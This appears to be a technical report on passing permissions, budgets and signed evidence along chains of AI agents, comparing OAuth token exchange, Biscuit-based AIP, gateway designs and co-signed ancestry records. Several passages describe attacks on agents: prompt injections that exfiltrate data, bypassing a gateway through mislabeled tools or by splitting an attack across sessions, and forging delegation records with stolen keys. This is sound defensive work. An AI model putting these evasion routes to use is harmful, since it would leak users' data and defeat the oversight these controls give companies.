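Suppose A starts with an OAuth token that the user approved. It identifies the user and A, permits A to read the ledger, and expires at 18:00. Passing it on would give B access to the ledger too, so A sends B a request in plain language, along with a service key that the company uses for all its business with B's firm. B does the same with C:

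| Hop | Instruction | Credential | What the recipient can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to A | The contract | Token approved by the user | The user, A, the ledger permission and the expiry time |
| A to B | "Make a revenue chart from this table" | The company's key for B's service | The request came from the company |
| B to C | "Clean this table and draw the chart" | B's firm's key for C's service | The request came from B's firm |
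| C to the charting tool | A title and three values | C's deployer's key for the tool | C's deployer is a customer |

The keys in the last three rows are valid, but they don't record the user, the $5 budget, the 18:00 deadline or the limit of two further delegations. A could write these limits into its message to B, but they would then be ordinary prompt text. B's model might leave them out of its request to C, and the charting service could not tell whether the user had agreed to them.

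Some tools do not check for a key. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a Knostic scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them.

### Token exchange records the chain

OAuth has had a partial remedy since January 2020. Under IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a service can trade a token it has received for a new one that suits its next call. In the standard's example, a front-end service receives a user's token and sends it to an authorization server. The server returns a different token, valid for one minute, which the front end uses to call a back-end service.

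The new token can also record who is acting for the user. If A, B and C each took part in an exchange, the charting service might receive this:

```json
{
  "sub": "user@company.example",
  "aud": "https://charts.example.com",
  "scope": "make-chart",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-c",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-b",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies the user. The outermost `act` entry identifies the current actor, C, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest, A. An investigator could read the whole chain from this token.

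Recording the chain does not narrow anyone's authority. The standard requires the charting service to decide using only the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat A and B as background. An `act` entry also only identifies an agent. An expiry time has no meaning inside it, so the token could not show that A had until 18:00 and gave B until 17:30.

The authorization server chooses the scope of each new token. The standard suggests narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but as Muruaga points out, it does not define how scope must shrink from hop to hop. If the server's policy is careless, C could get more authority than B, and the token's history would still be accurate. A related field, `may_act`, can restrict who may act for the user, but not how much they may do.

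The history is also only as reliable as the server that wrote it, because that server signs the finished token and A and B sign nothing to confirm their own hand-overs. In the quarterly report example, the three companies would probably each run an authorization server, and these servers would need to trust one another before the exchanges could work.

### Transaction tokens and the drafts for agents

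*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token for calls inside one organisation. When a request arrives from outside, a central service issues a signed token that lasts for minutes at most. Each internal service checks the token and passes it on unchanged. In the paper's example, the token for an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares contains the action, the stock and the quantity, so a compromised service cannot change 100 shares to 1,000 without invalidating the signature. The company with the quarterly report could put the contract's identifier and purpose in such a token, and its ledger system could check them on every call.

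The design does not extend to B. A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security policies, and every system outside that domain must reject it. The draft refers to a separate specification for calls between domains.

Two of its rules also fit a delegation contract badly. Recipients must ignore any field they do not recognize, so a service that does not recognize a delegation limit would proceed without enforcing it. A service can also request a replacement token, which cannot permit more than the original but may last longer, so the company would need its own rule to enforce the 18:00 deadline.

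Several proposals extend this work to agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF, adds an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that started its work. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors across token exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent actors in several types of token.

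| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Published in January 2020 |
| Transaction Tokens, draft 11 | Working group consensus by August 2026; submission for final approval planned for December |
| Transaction Tokens For Agents | Individual draft, due to expire on 23 November 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains | Individual draft, due to expire on 17 December 2026 |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | Individual draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 |

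These dates mean that a company could not yet rely on the three agent proposals as stable standards. They do not show that anyone has abandoned the work, because drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to contact a server whenever it needs a narrower token. A macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, lets the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone.

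The company starts with a secret root key, k, and an identifier for the token. It then computes

s₀ = H(k, identifier)

where H is a keyed hash, a function whose result only someone with the key can calculate. Each new restriction uses the previous result as its key:

s₁ = H(s₀, "expires at 18:00")

s₂ = H(s₁, "may only make a chart")

s₃ = H(s₂, "expires at 17:15")

The token contains the identifier, the restrictions in readable form and only the latest result. Suppose the company adds the first restriction, A the second and B the third. C receives s₃ and can add a fourth restriction. To remove B's restriction, C would need s₂, but it cannot reverse the hash to get s₂ from s₃.

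To check the token, a service starts from k and repeats the calculation. If the result is s₃, nobody has changed or removed a restriction, and the service can then check that the request meets all three. But this check requires k, and anyone who has k can create a new token without any restrictions. Sharing k may be acceptable inside one company, but it would be unwise to give k to a charting vendor, which could then forge permission to read the ledger.

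Biscuit, a more recent token format, replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks, and the company signs the first one with its private key. Each block contains the public key that must verify the next block. The token also carries the private key that matches the last block's public key, so its holder can add a block. Once B has added a block, the token C receives does not contain the private key B used, so C cannot replace B's block with a less restrictive one. The charting vendor can verify the whole series with the company's public key but cannot use that key to forge a token.

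Biscuit's restrictions use Datalog, a small logic language, so one rule can combine conditions on the tool, the time and the agent that passed on the task.

The cryptography prevents B from widening the permissions A gave it, but it does not check whether A gave B the right ones. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that adds restrictions with macaroons but chooses the initial scope by comparing its meaning with the task. If A's software chooses that scope badly, every later signature or hash could still be correct.

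### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. It adds a way to look up an agent's public key and specifies that the token goes in a header of an MCP request or in the metadata of an A2A task.

AIP's tokens are called invocation-bound capability tokens. The first block sets the overall limits, and each delegation adds a block that records the delegate, its narrower permissions and the reason for the hand-over. In Prakash's example, an orchestrator may use any tool and spend $5. It gives a research agent two tools and $0.50, and the research agent gives a temporary helper one tool and $0.10. The helper can add a final block with the cost and a digest of the result, but this is only the helper's own account unless someone else also signs it. For a single call with no delegation, AIP uses a shorter, conventional signed token.

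| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a single-hop token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Checking a token with five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Size with five delegations | 2,196 to 2,448 bytes |
| Time added to an MCP call | 0.18 to 0.22 ms |
| Time added to a delegation between two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of about 2.75 seconds |

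These measurements come from one computer, and the last is an average of only ten runs. They leave out the time to fetch another company's public key over the internet, but even 100 milliseconds for that would be short compared with the models' response time.

Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attacks in a test. These were six attacks repeated 100 times each, so the test is closer to six cases than to 600. Conventional signed tokens stopped four of the six. They missed a delegation beyond the limit and a hand-over with no stated reason, because they cannot check for either. The results are good evidence that the software enforces AIP's own rules. They do not cover an agent that misuses a permission it has, which Prakash treats as outside the protocol's scope.

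### Attenuation, step by step

These tokens enforce attenuation, which can be stated formally. Let Pᵢ be the permitted actions at hop i, Rᵢ the permitted readers, tᵢ the expiry time, nᵢ the number of further delegations allowed and bᵢ the spending ceiling. When an agent passes on a task,

Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ and Rᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Rᵢ

tᵢ₊₁ = min(tᵢ, the time requested)

nᵢ₊₁ = nᵢ − 1, provided that nᵢ ≥ 1

bᵢ₊₁ ≤ bᵢ

Prohibitions work in the opposite direction, because a delegate inherits all the existing ones and may receive more.

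In the original contract, neither C's deployer nor the charting vendor could read ledger figures. Suppose the finance director approves both, and the company issues a new contract to A. The terms could then narrow like this:

| Term | A receives | A gives B | B gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read the Q3 ledger, write a draft, make a chart | Make a chart | Make a chart with tool version 2.3.1 |
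| Readers | Finance team, auditor, B's firm, C's deployer, charting vendor | B's firm, C's deployer, charting vendor | C's deployer, charting vendor |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 17:30 | 17:15 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spending ceiling | $5 | $3 | $1 |

C's call to the charting tool at 17:12 meets every term. If C tried to pass the cleaning to a fourth agent, the check would fail because C has no delegations left. If B had requested an expiry of 19:00 for C, C would still have received B's own expiry of 17:30, the earlier of the two.

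B could not have added C's deployer to the readers by itself, but the finance director could, because the company owns the figures and can issue a wider contract. A request for this kind of approval therefore has to go back to the start of the chain.

A program can make these comparisons only if everyone uses the same terms. It can find the earlier of two times, but it cannot determine whether B's "render a figure" falls under A's "make a chart". *Overlaying Governance* leaves the designers of each system to define which permissions fall under which others.

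### Two delegates with $3 each

Attenuation does not keep total spending within a shared budget. Suppose A gives B $3 for the chart and gives another agent, D, $3 to check the report's text. Both amounts are below A's ceiling of $5, so both tokens are valid. If B and D each spend their full allowance, the report costs $6, which exceeds the ceiling.

Neither token contains any sign of the other, and B and D may work for companies that have never had any contact. The condition that matters is a total:

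amount already spent + all outstanding allowances ≤ $5

Someone therefore has to keep a running account. A could do this by deducting B's $3 and offering D no more than $2, but a faulty or compromised A could issue two $3 tokens from the same starting token. A service outside the agents would be a safer place to keep the account, reserving money before each paid call. It would have to process reservations one at a time, or two simultaneous requests might both draw on the same $5.

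A central account removes one of the main advantages of tokens that agents can narrow offline, because every paid call needs a connection to the account. The company could instead divide the money in advance, giving $3 to B and $2 to D. This needs less communication, but D might run out while B still has money left.

AIP does not track total spending. Its budget is a ceiling on each token, and the verifier checks only that the declared amount is not negative. C could overspend even with a single token by using its $1 allowance with two different tools. Prakash leaves cumulative spending to the software that runs the agents. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents, along with runtime enforcement.

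The delegation limit also needs a shared count, because it restricts only the length of each chain. If B and D each delegate once more, the task has gone through four delegations instead of two.

### Session history in Bounded Agents

Muruaga's design, introduced in *Bounded Agents*, keeps shared state in a gateway outside the models. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which holds the session's permissions, budgets and history. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the delegate's role:

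S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Here R is the set of permitted resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the forbidden combinations. A delegate may do only what both scopes allow and is bound by the prohibitions of both. It also inherits the record of what the session has already used, so a hand-over does not reset the budget.

Muruaga proves that the resources an agent could damage never increase along a chain, assuming that the gateway narrows scope at every hop, carries the used budget forward and scores each resource consistently. The proof covers a single chain. If A delegates to B and D in parallel, the gateway must also add together the budget that B and D use.

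If X contains the pair "read" and "send outside", the gateway checks the session's history and blocks an agent that has read a file from sending an external message. An attacker might avoid this pair by reading a secret, writing it to another file and sending that file internally, so the gateway can also look for longer ordered sequences of actions.

A second proof shows that no sequence of admitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. It assumes that the list covers at least one necessary pair for every such outcome, that the list stays fixed during a session and that the gateway admits actions one at a time. The first assumption does most of the work, as the tests show:

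| Attacks that succeeded | No defence | Complete list | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft, InjecAgent benchmark (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent benchmark (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

Most of the direct attacks still worked because they needed only one permitted action. In a second benchmark, the gateway blocked 340 of 400 attacks. The other 60 used two tools that sent data out but were labeled "write", so the rule against sending did not apply.

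In the live tests with an inserted attack call, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded without the gateway, depending on the type of task, and none succeeded with it. Across all types of attack, 18 of 609 got past the gateway. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four exploited a missing pair. On an idle laptop, 99% of the gateway's decisions took at most 0.24 milliseconds.

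The quarterly report would be an awkward case for this design because A has to read the ledger and send figures to B's firm, and a company would want to forbid that pair of actions. The design allows a declared purpose to lift the ban on a pair before the session begins. Once the company had lifted it, this rule would no longer stop A from sending the ledger to someone else, and the company would have to rely on its list of readers.

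The history also covers only one session. An attack split across two sessions succeeded in Muruaga's own test, which Muruaga documents as a limitation of the design. If the company, B's firm and C's deployer each ran a separate gateway, one could record that A read the ledger and another that C sent figures out, but neither would have a record of both.

### Scope and depth in Overlaying Governance

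*Overlaying Governance* does not put the limits in a token. It keeps a graph of who has delegated to whom and consults it at every access. An agent may open a file only if it meets three conditions:

1. A person who may open the file is at the start of a delegation chain.
2. Every link from that person to the agent is still valid.
3. The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the file.

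A scope here is a project, department or similar group of resources, and it can contain other scopes. Suppose Bob has permission to read an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can read the folder while it has a session in the engineering department's scope. It loses access when the hour ends, when its session leaves the scope or when Bob loses his permission.

A company can limit depth by defining a separate relation for each level, up to a fixed number. But the system cannot count in general, so it could not add up B's and D's spending by itself.

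The design comes with a proof that any agent it admits meets all three conditions. The proof rests on six assumptions about the company's existing access rules:

- the names of the new relations are not already in use
- delegation chains start only with people
- those people already have the permission they pass on
- the system stores people and agents as separate types
- the definitions are not circular
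- permission for a folder extends to the files inside it, if delegation relies on this

The guarantee keeps every agent within the permissions of the user who started the chain but, unlike full attenuation, does not require C to have less access than B. If C has a session in a wider scope than B does, C may open files that B cannot, as long as the user could open them.

The researchers tested the system on synthetic versions of Google Drive and Slack. In the largest Drive test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the agent rules. The mean time more than doubled because some checks were much slower. The median time to add a delegation was between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds. The tests measured speed and did not include attacks. The design also assumes a central trust domain, so B's firm and C's deployer would have to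 let the company's system check their agents' actions.

### Binding the other records to the task

A token can carry a record in full or carry only its digest. The choice depends mainly on the record's size and on who needs to read it:

| Record | How it could travel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation contract | In full | It is short, and every check uses it |
| Data labels | With the data, with a digest in the token | Each agent needs the labels when it handles the data |
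| AI SBOM and agent BOM | As a digest and a link | They can be long, and many tasks share them |
| Tool definition | As a digest | The agent's host already has the text |

An AIP token with five delegations takes up less than 2.5 KB, and the headers that carry such tokens are usually limited to 8 KB. The contract for the quarterly report, at roughly 1 KB, would fit, but an SBOM with thousands of components would not. AIP allows software to send a reference in place of any token larger than 4 KB.

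With a digest of its AI SBOM in the token, B's firm could not change the file unnoticed after the leak. But a digest is of little use if nobody can get the original file, so the company should keep its own copy of anything investigators might need.

Digests can also reveal short records. B's firm could compute the digests of the labels "internal", "confidential" and "restricted" and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the label before computing the digest prevents this, and the company can send that value only to recipients who need to read the label.

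The same technique allows selective disclosure. The company computes a separate digest for each term of the contract, each with its own random value, and signs the whole set. A can then show B the deadline and the permitted tool while hiding the finance director's name. The signature still covers the hidden terms. Hiding terms suits background details better than limits, because B cannot obey a limit it has not seen.

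Agents may want to hide parts of the chain too. Some of Prasad and colleagues' six profiles disclose the full chain, while others disclose a subset of it or only the current actor. B's firm might prefer to disclose only the current actor so that customers do not learn who its suppliers are. But if the charting service sees only C, it cannot check whether B narrowed what it received from A and must trust the token's issuer. AIP can reveal too much, because every delegation block must contain a reason, so "chart for unpublished Q3 results" would travel all the way to the charting vendor.

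For C's call at 17:12, a gateway in front of the charting tool could bring the records together:

1. It verifies the signatures and checks that the token has not expired.
2. It checks the action and tool version against the contract, and the tool's definition against its digest.
3. It compares the data's label with the list of readers.
4. It checks that nobody has cancelled the task and reserves the cost from the shared budget.
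5. It runs the call only if every check succeeds.

If C's deployer runs this gateway, the deployer is checking its own agent, and if the charting vendor runs it, the vendor sees the contract. With AIP, a server can announce that it rejects calls without a token, but a server that does not support AIP would probably ignore the header and accept the call.

Approvals need an even tighter link to the task. Muruaga's gateway ties each approval to a digest of the exact action, its target and its settings, and accepts it only once. The finance director's approval to send one table to C's deployer therefore could not be used to send a different table, or to send that table to another company.

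### Stopping work that has begun

Suppose the finance director cancels the report at 16:50. A stops, but C already has a token that is valid until 17:15. If nothing else changes, C can call the charting tool at 17:12, 22 minutes after the cancellation. Zhou and Zhang identify the general problem that a delegate may carry on after the agent above it has changed its plan.

The simplest precaution is to use tokens that expire quickly. AIP's first version relies on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent's public record may point to a list of revoked keys, but Prakash's software does not check it. If the company issued five-minute tokens, C could continue for at most five minutes after a cancellation. But A and B would have to stay available to renew the tokens, and an interruption could stop legitimate work.

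In *Overlaying Governance*, the company can delete the link between the user and A. At the next check, A, B and C all lose the access that depended on that link. This is faster, but it may not stop C if another user with the same permission has also delegated to it. The check only requires that some valid path to the file exists, so C would keep its access even if it were working on the cancelled report. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, is designed to keep an agent's access while another independent path remains. That makes sense for an agent with several customers, but cancelling a single job requires a task identifier in each request and a check that the task is still active.

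Some effects can outlast any token. A queued message may still be sent after the cancellation, and if a confirmation goes missing, an agent may repeat a call that has already succeeded. C's deployer also keeps any figures it received before revocation.

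## Signed evidence of outputs and delegation

Suppose ledger figures appear online the next morning in a file that looks like C's cleaned table. An investigator would want to know who released that exact file and whether B's firm had approved the hand-over to C. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) argue that each question needs its own evidence.

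A valid permission token cannot contain the digest of C's table, because the token existed before C made the table. It also may not prove that both companies agreed to a particular hand-over. For example, if C's deployer holds a request that came with the service key of B's firm, the key proves only that the sender had access to the service.

### Signing each output

In Liu and Yu's design, the deployer's runtime signs each output. The runtime is the ordinary program that runs the agent and sends out its results. When C finishes the table, the runtime takes these steps:

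1. It computes a SHA-256 digest of the exact bytes it is about to send.
2. It puts the digest in a record with the deployer's name, the creation and expiry times, a reference to the parent's record, C's position in the chain and a random number used only once.
3. It signs the whole record with the deployer's key.

The agent never holds the key or fills in these fields. An attacker who hijacks C's model could change the table but not the deployer named in the record. AIP, by comparison, lets an agent sign a digest of its own final result.

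To check the record, A's software looks up the deployer's public key in a registry and verifies the signature and dates. It then recomputes the digest from the table it received. It can also reject a record whose random number it has seen before, which stops someone from presenting an old record as new.

The digest helps only if the investigator has the same bytes. If the website shows a screenshot or just three revenue figures, no digest will match. If B forwarded C's table unchanged, both deployers' records would contain the same digest, so the investigator could not tell whose copy leaked.

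### Linking each delegate to its parent

A separate part of the record links each agent to the one that delegated to it. Liu and Yu compare three ways to make this link. In a signed list, B's record contains a digest of A's record:

p = H(v_A)

where v_A is A's record and H is SHA-256. B's deployer signs its own record, including p. If someone later changes A's record, its digest no longer matches p. If someone removes B's record from the middle of the chain, C's record refers to a parent that is missing. Each record also contains its depth, so a verifier can detect a shortened chain.

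The Merkle variant replaces p with a tree-structured digest of all the records in the chain so far. A verifier can then confirm that one ancestor belongs to a long chain without seeing every record. This saves little in a chain of three agents, and a verifier who wants to detect missing records still needs the whole chain.

Only the child's deployer signs the link in these two designs. The co-signed graph requires both deployers to sign any hand-over between them. They sign the same text:

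τ = (protocol label, H(v_A), v_B without its list of link signatures)

where v_B is B's record, including the digest of B's output. A's signature shows that its deployer authorised this hand-over, and B's signature shows that its deployer accepted it. B's runtime then signs the completed record. If one company runs both agents, its own signature is enough.

### When B's deployer loses its key

Suppose a thief steals the signing key of B's deployer and publishes a table of ledger figures. To shift the blame, the thief creates a false record of A delegating the release to B. The thief has a copy of A's earlier record, which the parties that verify the chain can read.

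With the signed list, the thief computes the digest of A's record, puts it in the false record and signs with B's key. Every check succeeds because A never had to sign anything. With the Merkle variant, the thief recomputes the tree's digest, and the verifier again accepts the claim.

With the co-signed graph, the thief also needs A's signature on τ. If the thief copies A's signature from the genuine chart hand-over, the verifier rejects the claim, because that signature covers the genuine chart's digest and random number. Liu and Yu prove that the thief's chance of success is negligible as long as A's key is safe and the signature scheme and hash function are sound, whereas in the other two designs the thief always succeeds.

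The advantage is specific to this case:

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Signed list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | Claim A as a parent | Accepted | Rejected |
| A's | Change A's record after B has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One company's | Rewrite the end of a chain that the company runs alone | Accepted | Accepted |
| A's and B's | Invent a hand-over between them | Accepted | Accepted |

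A's signing service must also check each request against the tasks A delegated. If it signs whatever B's deployer sends, the thief can get a signature by requesting one.

The extra signature makes B depend on A's deployer, and the delegation fails if that deployer is offline, does not reply or refuses to sign. In Liu and Yu's live test, the parent signed after the child had produced its text, because τ includes the output's digest. A refusal at that stage would leave B without a valid record, but B would already have the ledger figures. The co-signature therefore works better as evidence than as access control.

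### What the tests measured

Liu and Yu report that checking ancestry on a laptop took an average of 24.3 microseconds per hop for the signed list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. They tested chains of depth five, and the times exclude the separate check of each output record.

They also ran a small live workflow. A parent found a child agent through its A2A card and sent it a task. The child called an MCP tool and wrote an answer with a language model on the same laptop. Each condition had 30 tasks:

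| | No evidence | Signed list | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed verification | Not applicable | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mean time for the whole task | 770.8 ms | 826.2 ms | 813.1 ms |
| Size of the evidence | 0 bytes | 1,868 bytes | 2,096 bytes |
| False claim signed only with the child's key | Nothing to check | Accepted | Rejected |

The co-signed graph added 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%. This is a rough estimate, because the signed list was slower despite requiring less work, which suggests ordinary variation between runs affected the averages. Running the model took 681.3 of the 813.1 milliseconds, so evidence accounted for little of the total.

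In a cloud test, the researchers put the parent's signer, the child's signer and a coordinator on three Amazon machines in separate availability zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed verification. Creating the evidence took 3.651 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 5.015. The system rejected a reused record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key, and it issued no record when the parent refused to sign.

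The cloud times exclude encrypted connections, a dedicated key-management service and the model's response time. The researchers ran every service themselves, so the tests do not measure how long companies would take to agree on keys or fix a failed signature.

Finally, they altered valid chains in 27,000 trials, for example by removing a middle record or moving a record to another chain. The software accepted none of the altered chains. This is good evidence that the software applies its stated rules, but the trials don't cover kinds of attack the researchers left out.

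### Trust in the runtime and the key registry

The signatures are useful only if the runtime signs what it actually releases. C's deployer could modify its runtime to send the ledger figures to a second recipient without creating a record. The record for B would still be valid and would not show the other copy.

The registry must also control who can join. Otherwise, an attacker could register a company with a name similar to that of B's firm and sign valid records. In Liu and Yu's prototype, each verifier keeps its own list of approved deployers and their public keys, much as a browser keeps a list of trusted certificate authorities.

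When agents choose helpers as they work, the company's registry may not include every helper's deployer. If B finds C during the task and C's deployer isn't registered, A cannot verify C's record. The company could require B to use only registered deployers, or the three companies could rely on a shared registry. Someone would have to decide who may join the shared registry and remove stolen keys from it quickly.

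### What an append-only log adds

Liu and Yu's design works without a public log, so an investigator sees only the records that someone presents. After a leak, B's firm could withhold a record or sign a backdated replacement. Emirdag (2026) argues in *SCITT AI Agent Execution* that operators' own logs are weak evidence because operators can change them and no third party vouches for them.

An independent append-only log makes such changes easier to detect. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a general design known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It could work like this for the chart:

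1. B's firm signs a statement containing the digest of its output record.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which runs the log.
3. The service checks the signature and its own rules for admission, then adds the statement to the log.
4. The service returns a signed receipt, which B sends to A with the chart.

A can check the receipt without contacting the service. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results until one digest, the root, remains. To connect B's entry to the root, the receipt needs three other digests in a log with eight entries and 20 in a log with about a million.

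The receipt limits backdating. If the log recorded B's statement at 17:06, B's firm cannot have written it after the leak. The receipt also helps if a thief took the signing key at 20:00, because the investigator can still rely on the signature on the 17:06 entry, whereas a signature with no independent time might be the thief's. The log's order may differ from the order of signing, because B might sign a statement at 16:30 and register it half an hour later.

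The log should also give every reader the same history, so B's firm could not show the company one version and a regulator another. An auditor with access can repeat the service's checks and look for inconsistencies.

Registration does not make a statement true, and Birkholz and colleagues note that a signer can register only some of its statements. They therefore advise recipients to reject statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust. The company could put this rule in its contract with B's firm and refuse any chart without a receipt. The rule would not reveal a second, unsigned copy sent elsewhere.

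Each SCITT statement has one signer, but a hand-over in the co-signed graph has two. B's firm could register a digest of the co-signed record under its own signature. Slides for a July meeting (IETF, 2026) outline another option, where one statement carries several signatures and the service must verify them all.

### Adopted standards and personal proposals

SCITT itself is general. It does not define what a record of an agent's action should contain, and many people have proposed formats for this. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the documents and their status in late November 2026:

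| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| SCITT architecture, RFC 9943 | Published as a Proposed Standard in June 2026 |
| Programming interface for registering statements | Adopted by the working group and approved; awaiting publication |
| Two formats for log receipts | Adopted by the working group; one is under final review |
| Agent Action Capsule, AI Agent Execution, AI-Agent Action Receipts and similar drafts | Personal proposals |

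The working group has not adopted any of the 39 related drafts, which include all the formats for agent actions. The July slides suggest that agent records may move to a separate group on auditing, which did not exist at the time.

Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, proposes one of the more detailed formats. A Capsule records a single action and its outcome, so it could cover C's call to the charting tool, which lies outside the record of hand-overs between agents. With invented entries, it might contain:

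| Subject | Entry for the call at 17:12 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Executed |
| Effect | Confirmed, with a digest of the returned chart |
| Checks before the call | Permitted readers: pass |
| Human decision | None |
| Evidence from the charting vendor | None |
| Independent log | Registered |

C's software may mark the effect as confirmed only if it includes a digest of the vendor's reply. If no reply arrives, it can record only that it sent the request. Mih also requires Capsules for blocked and failed actions, because a log of only successful calls cannot show that a safety check ever stopped an action.

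"Confirmed" here means only that the vendor said it had deleted the figures. If the vendor had kept them and sent the same reply, C's Capsule would still correctly record that reply, so the record doesn't give the investigator proof of deletion.

Evidence from the other party has three grades: none, an acknowledgment of receipt, or a result that both parties signed. Mih's basic verifier assigns the grade based on the form of the entries, without checking the other party's signature. An investigator would therefore need to get the vendor's own record and verify it separately.

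*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) adds references to the permission for an action and to the memory the agent relied on. If C had permission to call the charting service but did so because of a hostile document in its memory, the combined record could show both facts. Rampalli stresses that a reference proves nothing until someone follows it and checks the result.

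These drafts do not yet give companies a common format. According to the July slides, each draft has its own rules for turning a record into bytes before hashing it, so two companies can compute different digests for the same information. Mih reports some progress, with seven parties exchanging and checking records at a hackathon. But Mih's November revision accepts only the fourth version of the Capsule format, so a company that adopted an earlier version would need to keep its old software to check old records.

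### Keeping the evidence

Signed evidence can accurately record a harmful output. If a prompt injection makes C put ledger figures in a public message, C's runtime will sign the message just as it would sign a chart. The record helps the investigator find the deployer and cancel its access, but the figures are already public.

The investigator also needs the original files, because nobody can reconstruct a table from its digest. That need conflicts with a contract that requires C to delete its copies when the task ends. C's deployer could delete the table and keep only the signed record, while the company keeps the extract it sent and the chart it received. But the cleaned table may never reach the company, so B's firm would have to return it with the chart, or the contract would have to require someone to store it for a fixed period.

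Mih allows a record to include a promise to keep a file until a certain date or delete it by a certain date. The record identifies who made the promise but does not prove that they fulfilled it.

Checking old evidence also requires old keys. If B's firm replaces its key in December, an investigator who examines the October report in March needs the previous public key and the date it stopped being valid. Liu and Yu's prototype does not include a production system for replacing keys. Signature algorithms can also become unsafe. Mih proposes registering the old evidence again under a newer algorithm, but this must happen before anyone can forge signatures with the old algorithm.

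### What the evidence can expose

Nobody can remove a Capsule from an append-only log, so Mih recommends recording only fields on an approved list. User names, account identifiers and passwords must stay out even as digests, because an attacker can work out short values like these by guessing, as with short data labels.

The revenue figures have the same weakness. C's call contained 41, 44 and 47. An outsider who knows the format and expects three whole numbers below 100 has only a million combinations to try, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The outsider could then learn the results from the digest before publication. The random value that protects short labels would prevent this too, but the company must keep it so an investigator can repeat the calculation.

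The records can also expose business relationships. With Liu and Yu's full ancestry check, A can see which deployer B used, and C's deployer may learn who B's customer is. Even a log that holds only digests has timestamps and signers' names. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone could combine a log with related data to work out the order in which a supplier built, signed and uploaded its products. A burst of entries from B's firm before each quarterly announcement could also suggest to a competitor who the firm's customer is.

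References to an agent's memory can reveal which sources it has read. Rampalli advises verifiers not to keep this information after the check, although an investigator may need it months later. The companies could restrict access to the log and let an independent auditor inspect it after an incident. Competitors would then learn less, but fewer outsiders could detect a dishonest log operator.

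## What current tools lose along the way

Suppose the company builds agent A with the LangGraph framework and gets A's access token from its usual OAuth provider. The agents and the charting tool communicate over A2A and MCP, as before. The company also runs a BOM generator each time it releases a new version of A.

### The quarterly report, hop by hop

The table follows the default rules of A2A 1.0, the July 2026 version of MCP, and OAuth. Some records, such as the budget, should travel down the chain with the task, while others, such as the tool's version, should come back with the chart. "No" means the standard messages don't carry the record in either direction.

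| Record | At the start | Between A and B | Between B and C | Between C and the charting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Yes, from the generator | No | No | No |
| Model used | Name and version, but no digest for a rented model | No | No | No |
| Agent's tools and permissions | Only in a file the company writes itself | Skills on the agent card | Skills on the agent card | The tool list, but not C's permissions |
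| Tool version | No field in MCP's tool definition | No | No | The server's own statement |
| Data label | Yes, in the ledger system | No | No | Only with an extension that both sides support |
| User's identity and permission | Yes, in the OAuth token | Only with token exchange | Only with token exchange | Only with token exchange |
| Budget, deadline and delegation limit | As text in the request | Only if A's model repeats them | Only if B's model repeats them | No |
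| Signed record of the hand-over | No | No | No | No |

Where the table lists "no", developers can still add their own metadata to A2A and MCP messages, but the recipient has to understand it.

MCP does protect the token itself. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, point out that its authorisation rules tie each token to one server, so a token for the ledger would not work at the charting service. The rules also provide for short-lived tokens and revocation.

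### Four ways to lose a record

Sometimes the format has no place for the information. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, MCP's authorisation rules do not record the chain of agents behind a request, so C's token would not show the charting server that the job came through A and B. Fixing this requires a new standard or a private agreement.

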